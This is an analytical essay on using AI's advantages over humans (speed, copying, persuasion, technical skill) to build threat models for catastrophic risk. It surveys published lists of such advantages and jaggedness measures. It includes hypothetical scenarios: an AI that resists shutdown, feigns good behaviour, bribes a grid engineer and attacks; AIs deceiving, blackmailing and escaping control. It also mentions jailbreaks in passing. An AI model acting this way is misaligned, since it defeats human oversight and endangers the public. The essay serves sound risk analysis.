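# AI's uneven advantages over humans as a starting point for catastrophic-risk threat models

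## Capability asymmetries and threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with which means and against which target. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers write threat models to find a system's weak points before an attacker does. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* (2020), written by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did enough. AI companies, governments and independent researchers now ask much the same questions about AI systems.

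According to OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a guide from a software security foundation, threat modelling typically produces a prioritised list of security improvements. Teams need priorities because they cannot test an AI system for every harm or defend every target. For example, a team with a month for testing may have to choose between checking whether a model can talk a bank clerk out of a password and checking whether it can find a flaw in the bank's software. A threat model gives the team reasons for choosing one over the other.

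Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or severe, lasting disruption of society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophe as affecting about a tenth of the world's population but allowing eventual recovery, whereas an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. It also sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor brings about. Because catastrophes are rare, people who write threat models for them have few past cases to work from and must imagine most of the scenario. Their starting point therefore shapes the result more than it would in a field with good accident statistics.

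### Asymmetries and two ways of using them

A threat model can start from the ways AI differs from people. A capability asymmetry is a large difference, in either direction, between what an AI system and a stated human baseline can do. The baseline is the group of people used for comparison, such as average adults, experts, or experts with their usual tools. It must be stated because the same model can be far ahead of the average adult and well behind a specialist with good software.

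Some of AI's advantages over humans are structural, meaning they follow from being software. A program can run day and night and exist in many copies, whatever its skills. Other advantages are learned, such as skill at finding software flaws, which a particular model gains through training. Forecasters can expect structural advantages in every future model, but they have to measure learned ones again with each release. AI systems also fail at things most people find easy, and researchers call this unevenness relative to humans "jaggedness". A common measure of a system's progress is its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

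What a system can do also depends on its affordances, the actions its surroundings allow, such as using the internet, spending money or running code. With such affordances, a model can work as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Developers can withhold affordances from a model that runs on their own servers, but not from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

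A threat modeller can start from what the system can do and work out which harms this makes possible (the capability-first method), or start from a harmful scenario and work out which capabilities it needs (the scenario-first method). These labels are shorthand rather than standard terms in the field, and most real analyses mix the two methods.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to the capability-first method. It examines uplift, the increase in an actor's chance or scale of success that comes from using AI. It separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The team, at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains.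 It then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker, and chose tests of how far a model reduces those requirements. The exercise changed the team's view of what to test, because existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, while models also showed significant potential in reconnaissance, in evading detection and in keeping a foothold inside a network. One limit is that the chains describe attacks that people already carry out, so they would omit any attack that no human ever found worth the trouble.

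### One danger, told twice

Take the danger that an AI system breaks into the computers that control a region's electricity.

In one version of the scenario, the AI wants to avoid being switched off and knows its operators would object to its plan. It behaves well for months while it finds an engineer at the grid company who is in debt, befriends him under a false name and buys his password. Then it waits for a freezing January night and attacks once. Someone planning for this scenario will want to protect engineers against bribery and watch AI systems for signs of a hidden agenda.

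Another threat model leaves the motive open and covers an attacker that is cheap to run, works around the clock and can operate as ten thousand copies. A human crew ignores most of the small firms that supply a grid operator, because each would take weeks to probe and most would yield nothing. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting in. A crew that manages five attempts a year has about a 0.5% chance of at least one success. Ten thousand independent attempts would produce ten break-ins on average, with about a one-in-22,000 chance of none. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the attempts would not be independent and the attacker's true odds could be a good deal worse. Still, the calculation supports shifting money toward fixing routine flaws at minor suppliers, limiting how many attempts a system accepts and having staff respond to alarms overnight.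 It applies whether the copies serve a criminal, a government or a goal of their own.

The second account stops at the break-in and doesn't explain how it would lead to a blackout. The story about the engineer at least covers the whole sequence.

The literature uses both scenarios and general arguments about AI's advantages, sometimes in the same essay. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes AIs that recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later, and that fake normal service on a company's servers. The corresponding part of Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* argues from the speed of transistors and the ease of duplicating software. Karnofsky's scenario also depends on the enormous number of copies a developer could run, since without them the AIs would be a small group with ordinary human skills.

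### Why people picture a human

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people apply human assumptions to non-human minds. Other people were possibly the strongest selection pressure on individual humans, who had to cooperate with them and avoid being exploited. Beliefs and motives can't be observed directly, so humans probably evolved mental mechanisms for inferring them from slight cues. Those mechanisms never had to deal with non-human minds to the same extent. Sotala's paper mainly lists machine advantages, but he includes this tendency as a human handicap. The evolutionary explanation is hard to check, but the tendency itself is easier to test, and Sotala cites an experiment on how people think about God.

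Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, played students eight short stories and then asked whether certain statements had appeared in them. In one story, a trapped boy prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, and God soon frees him. One test statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer, which the story does not say. Students wrongly accepted such statements 61% of the time, although they got 86% of the plain facts right. In a questionnaire, nearly all of them agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", an imaginary supercomputer with no central processor and sensors over the whole Earth. They did better, but still got only 49% of such statements right. Some remembered Uncomp as moving, though its description ruled this out and a quiz just beforehand had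 confirmed that they knew this.

A second experiment tested remedies. Barrett and Keil gave students the printed stories and unlimited time. Each score was accuracy on the telling items divided by accuracy on plain facts. Students free to think of God as they wished scored 62%. Those told to think of God as "radically different from a human" scored 56%, which was not a significant difference. Another group read about invented beings with godlike powers and could consult a written description of those powers throughout. They scored 93%.

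That result supports working from a written inventory, with some reservations. The groups had about sixteen students each, and the invented beings were new to them. Students who first rated a list of the same properties for God, and could look back at their ratings, scored 77%. People already have strong ideas about AI, many of them from fiction, so in this respect AI is probably closer to God than to the invented beings. A list should help, but perhaps not as much as the best score suggests.

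Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, disputes where the error comes from. The stories describe God as "answering" and "responding", and the boy's rescue comes "before long" even though God was busy elsewhere. "Though" makes sense there only if being busy in one place is an obstacle to acting in another. On this view, the students were competent readers following cues in the text, and narrative itself tends to make characters seem human. Westh proposed rerunning the experiment without the cues, but expected some of the effect to remain. The objection is a weak defence of threat scenarios, because a scenario is also a story and the verbs it uses for actions can carry the same cues. If Westh is right, though, better drafting would partly fix the problem, and a scenario in flat technical language would mislead less.

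More recent experiments deal with AI directly. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid participants for accurate guesses about what GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf in problems of risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They model the average guess as

average guess = average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice).

An *r* of 1 means people predict the AI's choices correctly, and an *r* of 0 means they predict what an average human would choose. In every problem, the average guess was much closer to the human choice than to the AI's, so *r* is below one half. Participants with more experience of AI guessed no better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave more as people expect.

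People often misjudge an AI system's abilities from the examples they have seen. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people inferring where a system would succeed from what it had already got right or wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because the models failed where people did not expect them to. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A threat modeller who makes the same assumption will expect a system that writes excellent attack code to be equally good at running a long operation, or will see it fail at something simple and stop worrying about the code.

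None of these participants was writing a threat model, and specialists with time and test results may do better. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) gives reason to doubt this, since using humans as a template makes an unfamiliar system feel predictable, and experts are under heavy pressure to appear competent. However, this argument rests on psychological theory and is not backed by measurements of experts.

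### The case for humanlike scenarios

Picturing an AI as a person may be partly justified, because AI systems learn from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This explains why models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for went on to express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. A person who adds flaws to a program unasked is probably malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, because a person who writes it on request is following instructions.

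Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is. It also covers only part of what a threat model needs, because it describes what an assistant is inclined to do, not how fast the assistant runs or how many copies of it exist. An AI with thoroughly human motives could still use its speed and its copies to attack in a way that no human could.

The other argument for humanlike scenarios is that people know how to defend against people. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) makes a related point about error. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation. Such safeguards carry over to AI to the extent that AI errs in human ways. Rotation, for example, would not help with AI, because it does not tire. Some tricks that fool people, such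 as pretending to be someone else, have also worked on language models, but so has writing a dangerous request in ASCII art, which would fool no human.

### What would decide between the methods

The question is whether threat models for catastrophic risk should start from an inventory of the differences between AI and people or from scenarios in which an AI behaves like a human adversary. The case for the inventory would be stronger if the differences were large against a fair human baseline and real incidents depended on them. The inventory would also need to direct testers or defenders to places the scenarios had missed. The case would be weaker if the inventory produced hundreds of possible harms with no way to rank them, or if weaknesses elsewhere usually stopped an attack before the AI's advantage mattered. For example, the ability to run ten thousand copies of an agent adds little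 threat if every copy fails at the third step of an attack.

Scenarios would gain support if AI systems in real incidents took routes that a human adversary would recognise, and if defences built against people stopped them. They would lose support if harm came by routes no human would bother with, or if systems kept failing at steps the scenarios assumed they could complete. Threat modellers can use both scenarios and capability asymmetries. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* recommends several representations of a system over a single ideal one, and warns against paying too much attention to adversaries or techniques. But a team with a fixed budget still has to decide which method to start from and which to use as a check.

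## The main lists of AI advantages

A team that wants to start from a list of AI's advantages over people can use an existing one. Researchers, security specialists and the head of an AI company have published such lists since at least 2012, for purposes ranging from judging whether machines could come to outweigh humanity to predicting which jobs AI would take over. A list's purpose affects which advantages it includes and which people AI is compared with, so an entry can matter less for a threat model than it first appears to.

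### Lists of what a digital mind could do

Sotala's survey covers "digital minds", which include AI and uploads (hypothetical human minds running as software). Sotala judged their advantages by optimisation power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. This is broader than intelligence because it includes the agent's allies and resources and its ability to gain more of them. Sotala worried that digital minds with goals very different from humanity's might collectively end up with more optimisation power than humanity.

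He sorts the advantages into four groups. The hardware group separates serial speed, which means taking one step after another faster, from parallel power, which means doing many things at once. A mind that thinks 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. Adding processors often helps less, because some steps have to wait for others. According to Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

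1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under ten times faster. The extra processors could still let a mind take on a larger problem or consider more things at once.

The self-improvement group covers better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and changes to motivation. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. He also includes freedom from boredom and fatigue in this group, because he treats boredom and fatigue as features of motivation that a designer could leave out.

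He lists easy copying, shared goals, clearer communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another under co-operation. He estimates that if home computers became a hundred times more powerful, a mind able to hijack as many of them as the best malware writers of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself. The last group covers human handicaps, such as mental shortcuts that give wrong answers and a tendency to believe whatever is socially useful.

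The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains two lists. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces one of them, which has ten hardware and software advantages and overlaps heavily with Sotala's. Much of it compares the components of brains and computers. For example, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. One software advantage is that a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid the disputes that slow down human organisations. A billion copies could also pool what each had learned in the past hour if they stored their memories in a common format.

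Bostrom's other list, of "cognitive superpowers", is closer to a threat model because it gives each ability a use in taking over the world. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, summarises the six entries:

- intelligence amplification, for improving the AI itself
- strategising, for overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money
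- technology research, for producing weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for paying for the rest

An AI could use some of these abilities to acquire others. For example, one that was very good at AI research might improve its own social skills. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI could be better at hacking than any individual expert and still fall well short.

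### Lists from computer security and industry

Schneier's lists began with a question about internet security, where attackers have long had the advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2018) credited computers with speed, scale and scope. It described people as slow and easily bored, but able to reason, adapt and find new kinds of vulnerability. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021) still listed only three advantages. Schneier had added sophistication by the time Harvard Magazine (2023) described his book *A Hacker's Mind*, and *How AI Will Change Democracy* (Schneier, 2024) applied all four to politics, law and public administration.

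Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Where AI Provides Value*, describe speed, scale, scope and sophistication as advantages in work generally, to help readers predict where AI will replace people. Scale means doing in millions of places what a person can do in one place at a time, scope means doing more kinds of things than any one person could, and sophistication means taking more factors into account. They advise looking for tasks in which one of the four is the bottleneck, because an AI can be useful there even if it is only adequate in other respects. Many customer service chatbots fail this test. Companies like them because they scale, but they often get in the way of customers who need help.

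An attacker could apply the same test, which resembles Rodriguez and colleagues' search for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. Schneier and Sanders also point out that, with a given amount of computing power, more scale usually means less sophistication. An attacker with a fixed number of chips may have to choose between running many copies of a small model and a few copies of a strong one, so a threat modeller can't simply add the advantages together.

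The four advantages also don't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. In 2018 Schneier expected AI to favour defence, because human limitations were the main reason defenders were behind. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) feared that AI would tip the balance completely towards attackers, because defenders had relied on having time to fix a flaw after it became known, and AI could exploit it first. They call their forecasts speculative and also describe how defenders could use AI to find and repair flaws. The 2018 and 2025 lists of AI's advantages were almost the same. The opposite conclusions came largely from assumptions about how attack and defence work, which such lists leave out.

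Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote his list to specify the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation as a whole. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including tasks that take weeks. Its training hardware could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow physical processes or other software might slow them down. The definition comes from his earlier essay on AI's benefits.

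Amodei then turns this inventory into a scenario in which a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He gives five answers: the country's own intentions, its use by others for destruction, its use by others to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change. His essay therefore uses both ways of building a threat model, starting from capabilities and then picturing them as a population of people. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the "geniuses" could have motives ranging from obedient to alien.

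A threat model's conclusions can depend on the speed figure it assumes. At 10 times human speed, an AI would do an eight-hour day's work in 48 minutes, and at 100 times, in less than five. A defender who took half an hour to respond would be in time at the lower speed but far too late at the higher one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match each firing of a neuron. This estimate describes what existing hardware could do in principle, so it gives little guidance about any particular model.

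### Structural and learned advantages

The lists often use different names for the same thing. The table groups their entries under five advantages and marks each as structural or learned.

| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom | Schneier | Amodei | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial speed | Faster components and internal communication | Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed | Structural |
| Patience | No boredom or fatigue | Hardware that does not tire | "Infinite patience" in teaching, outside the four dimensions | Works alone for days or weeks | Structural, but staying on task is learned |
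| Copying | Copyability, perfect co-operation, transfer of skills | Duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing | Scale | Millions of instances | Structural, but working together is partly learned |
| Technical knowledge | New mental modules (nearest match) | Hacking and technology research | Scope and sophistication | Above Nobel level in most relevant fields | Learned |
| Persuasion | Exploiting human biases, in passing | Social manipulation | A core competence, outside the four dimensions | Influence operations, among the risks | Learned |

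The last column is an interpretation, because none of these authors divides the advantages in quite this way. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, comes close. It argues that people overlook the collective advantages of AIs, which come from being able to be copied, merged and scaled and have "nothing to do with raw IQ". Patel was only 25% sure that his picture of AI-run firms was roughly right.

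Two of the listed advantages come only partly from being software. Software does not get tired, but an agent can still lose track of a long task. Amodei expects coherence over long periods to improve as systems become more capable. Similarly, any program is easy to copy, but the copies may be poor at dividing up work.

The distinction between structural and learned advantages matters most for an untested model. A threat modeller can assume that such a model has the structural advantages, though their size depends on the hardware, but can't assume that it has the learned ones. Schneier's essays show how quickly learned advantages can change. In 2018 he counted finding new kinds of vulnerability as a human strength. By 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that AI agents rivalled elite human hackers in sophistication and sometimes surpassed them, though they expected the most skilled people to keep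 an edge for a while. In both years he counted speed and scale as advantages of computers.

Structural advantages also multiply learned ones. If a model cannot find a certain kind of flaw, running a thousand copies of it will not help an attacker. Once a new model can find that flaw even occasionally, a thousand copies become a serious threat. A threat model that treats the two advantages separately would miss this increase in risk.

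### What the advantages depend on

Sotala thought digital minds might have only some of the advantages he listed, depending on how fast hardware improved and how easily people or the minds themselves could modify a mind. Superior processing power depends entirely on hardware, and better hardware greatly increases the advantage of copying. Perfect co-operation, the transfer of skills and the design of new mental modules depend more on minds being easy to understand and change. He also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which computers become powerful enough to run digital minds long before anyone writes the software. The first digital minds would then have far more computing power available than they needed.

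Today's AI comes closer to meeting the hardware condition. Amodei writes that by about 2027, computing clusters are projected to be large enough to run millions of instances of a powerful model. But this applies to companies with enormous data centres. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can copy the file as often as he likes but can run only as many copies as his hardware allows.

Current systems meet the other condition only in part. Developers can change a model by training it further, and can train different copies for different tasks. But Amodei describes training as more like "growing" a model than "building" it, and he lists deception, laziness and obsessions among the unwanted behaviours it has produced. Sotala expected that people could design an AI to be easy to understand, but that uploads would be harder to modify because nobody fully understood the brain. Today's models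 have turned out more like his uploads in this respect. They may also share some of the uploads' human handicaps. Sotala thought an AI might never have human biases, but Amodei reports that models take on humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from.

Poor understanding slows self-improvement but doesn't rule it out. Sotala noted that minds could still improve by systematically testing many variants. Amodei says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on its successors, and he thinks one generation of AI may build the next by itself within a year or two. This is self-improvement through a company's development process, with people still involved, rather than a lone program editing its own source code. For a threat modeller, this makes speed and copying safer assumptions than perfect co-operation or the instant transfer of any skill.

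### From many advantages to a decisive one

A long list of advantages can suggest that humans would certainly lose a conflict with AI. The philosopher John Danaher examined this inference soon after Sotala's paper appeared, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (Danaher 2013). He uses the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. The thesis supports a well-known argument that building AI that surpasses humans would likely lead to disaster, because such AI would likely be vastly more powerful than humanity and have goals that conflict with humanity's. Without a decisive advantage, an unfriendly AI would be no more worrying than unfriendly people already are.

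Danaher thought Sotala's advantages made a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but were "not quite enough in themselves". In his view, they also had to be the kind that could lead to a doomsday scenario or a runaway cycle of self-improvement. He found the connection to doomsday somewhat stronger, because it is easier to see how co-operating machines might overpower people. But he questioned whether machines would co-operate perfectly, since some self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine.

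Another gap in the argument is that the human baseline changes partway through. Sotala mostly compares a digital mind with a single human mind, and Schneier and Sanders compare AI with a worker, but a decisive advantage has to hold against everyone at once. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines such an advantage as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that technology that would have achieved this in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala does discuss organisations, which gain some parallel power by adding members but no serial speed, and which become less efficient as they grow. An AI's advantage over a company or an army is therefore likely to be smaller than over one person, but it would not disappear.

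Unlike Danaher, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that strong superiority in just one or two respects may be enough. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without having better brains. This supports the general point that modest advantages can have large effects. But the conquistadors also had many local allies and brought diseases that killed much of the population, so the example does not show that superior technology and planning were enough on their own. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that greater intelligence brings a matching increase in power. He observes that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

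A threat model for catastrophic risk does not need to settle this dispute, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world. Karnofsky argues that sheer numbers could be enough even without Bostrom's superpowers. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala 2019) introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of capability that is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. In a 2018 blog post about the same work, Sotala gives the example of an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people.

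This lower bar makes it important to know which advantages would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and which would reach that point soonest. None of the lists ranks its entries by danger. Sotala, for example, includes new senses for reading computer code alongside the ability to make thousands of copies, without saying which a defender should worry about first.

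## Measuring how lopsided an advantage is

To rank AI's advantages by danger, a threat modeller first needs to compare their sizes. Raw scores don't show whether a lead on a mathematics test is larger than a lead in finding software flaws, because the two are measured in different units. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose converting each score into a distance from human performance. They offer their numbers only as an illustration of the method.

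### From test scores to an index

An evaluator first chooses tasks, which can test cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs people give to AI. Lists of cognitive abilities are conveniently short, but they come from the study of humans, and Morris and colleagues warn that they may lead evaluators to overlook abilities that humans lack. Practical skills are probably more useful to a threat modeller because they correspond more closely to the steps of an attack. But one catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries, so any selection is partly arbitrary.

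The evaluator then picks a human baseline and finds the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on each task. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary.) The model's score on each task becomes a z-score:

*z* = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human mean. Some z-scores could be very large, and a task that no human can do would give an infinite one. The method therefore clips the scores, counting anything above a limit *C* as *C* and anything below −*C* as −*C*. The paper uses 3 as an example, which is close to the 99.9th percentile of people if their scores follow a normal distribution, and describes such a limit as somewhat arbitrary.

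The clipped scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation:

*J* = √( [(*z*₁ − *m*)² + (*z*₂ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the mean of the clipped scores. *J* is zero if the model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task. It can't exceed *C*.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. The mathematics task is AIME 2025, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students, and the visual reasoning task is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from patterns on a grid.

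| Model | Task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the z-scores. *J* is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, both now old models.

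The example's human baseline for mathematics is contestants, whom the paper treats as experts, but its baseline for visual reasoning is a more general group. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so both models would look considerably more lopsided if the baseline were average adults for both tasks.

### What a single number leaves out

From the older Gemini model to the newer one, *J* fell by about 0.6, while the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model was better at both tasks, but its profile was smoother because it had improved more on the task where the older model was weak. Morris and colleagues suggest that raising and evening out a model's weakest abilities may make it better able to carry out complex plans, so a lower *J* does not necessarily mean lower risk.

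*J* also doesn't show where a model's strengths lie. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength in mathematics and weakness in visual reasoning had been reversed, its index would still have been 1.50. A model that excels at hacking but persuades badly can have the same *J* as one with the opposite profile, though the two call for different defences. *J* doesn't measure overall ability either, so a model three standard deviations ahead of people at everything would have a *J* of zero.

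Clipping z-scores removes information about the largest advantages. Suppose human specialists find an average of 10 software flaws a month, with a standard deviation of 5. A model that finds 30 has a z-score of 4, and one that finds 10,000 has a z-score of 1,998. After clipping at 3, both models score 3, so a threefold lead looks the same as a thousandfold lead. This is a serious problem for structural advantages such as speed and copying, where very large leads are most likely.

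In the Gemini example, even a perfect score falls below the clipping threshold, with a z-score of only 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have a *J* of 0.47 and appear somewhat jagged, despite showing no weakness on either test.

The full profile avoids the first two problems because it keeps every task visible, and a threat modeller can add the unclipped scores. Which part matters most depends on the attack. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) notes that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance when one failure can be catastrophic. An attacker who tries thousands of small companies needs only one success, so the highest scores in the profile are the main concern. The lowest scores also matter if the attacker has to stay hidden in one network for months, since a single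 blunder can ruin the attack. Coey adds that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator for a very uneven system, because by the time its weakest skill reaches human level, its strongest will be far beyond it.

### Profiles of more recent models

Morris and colleagues left the measurement of particular models to future research. Two months later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, set out a fuller protocol. It covers ten mental faculties and rates a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. The comparison group should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. The protocol measures response speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. The paper's profiles are hypothetical because the team considers existing benchmarks inadequate.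 Many benchmarks are public, so their answers may have been in the models' training data, and coverage of areas such as attention, learning and social cognition has large gaps.

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) first gave older models such as GPT-4o an adapted version of a standard adult IQ test. The models generally scored at or above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory. All but one scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles.

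Several models reached the top of the memory scale, so the team wrote harder tests. The human version asks people to remember sequences of at most eight or nine items, while the new one goes up to 1,600. The team tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold. Progress was much faster on algebra puzzles given in words than on equivalent puzzles shown as pictures. The harder tests compare models with one another, so they track unevenness but don't measure the lead over people.

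A more current comparison with people is *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which covers models up to the end of August 2026. It combines published benchmark results for AI models and for nine tiers of people, from the average human to committees of experts. A single scale could not fit them all, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The analysis therefore gives every test-taker, human or AI, four abilities, and predicts scores with a formula of this form:

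expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

The *θ*s are the test-taker's abilities, and the *a*s measure how much the benchmark depends on each one. The benchmark's difficulty is *d*, the score from pure guessing is *g*, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

On scientific knowledge, the best models scored above every human tier. On a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, for example, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. But every model since 2023 has beaten the human baselines on this ability, which, according to the analysis, suggests that the tests measure breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. In long agentic tasks, the best models had roughly caught up with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average human but behind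 experts. The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models, so its results are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

These positions are uncertain because scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. The lab had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs reached a different solution that fitted the data equally well. In those runs, the average human was still ahead on abstract puzzles, and AI was about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks. AI's strength in scientific knowledge appears in both solutions, but a threat model shouldn't depend on exactly where an AI agent ranks among human professionals.

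The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. That may be reasonable for an exam, but in many attacks every step has to succeed. The lab tried a version in which success on a benchmark requires all of the relevant abilities at once, but could not get it to converge on a solution.

### Choosing the people to compare with

A large lead has different implications depending on the baseline.

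| Baseline | What a large AI lead would suggest |
|---|---|
| Average adult | AI could give unskilled people an ability they lack |
| Expert | A shortage of experts would no longer hold attackers back |
| Expert with the usual tools | Even skilled, well-equipped attackers would gain |
| People given equal time | AI could finish before anyone responds |
| People given equal money | Attacks that were never worth the cost could become worthwhile |
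| Defender who also uses AI | Attackers would stay ahead even after defenders adopt AI |

Benchmarks from 2026 use several of these baselines. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, compares them with biologists who have a PhD or equivalent experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task and were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked screenshots for AI use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. The AI agent trailed the better of two people on most tasks. The benchmarks cover different work, so their results aren't directly comparable, but an AI's lead over people working without AI could shrink once those people can use it.

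*TasteVal* (2026), which measures skill at choosing experiments, comes closest to giving humans and AI equal resources. Human experts and AI systems get the same time, computing power and AI model to write the code. Its baseline is the best human attempt at each task, whereas *ABC-Bench* uses the average expert score. The best attempt is harder to beat than the average, so the same model could look superhuman against an average baseline and ordinary against a best-attempt one.

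Comparing humans and AI at equal cost can change the measured advantage even more. *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists $200 for each finished task. Suppose an expert would charge about the same for another task, and a model can attempt it for $2 with a 5% chance of success. The model looks far worse than the expert on a single attempt, but $200 buys a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is to log in to a computer and much harder when it is to design a working organism.

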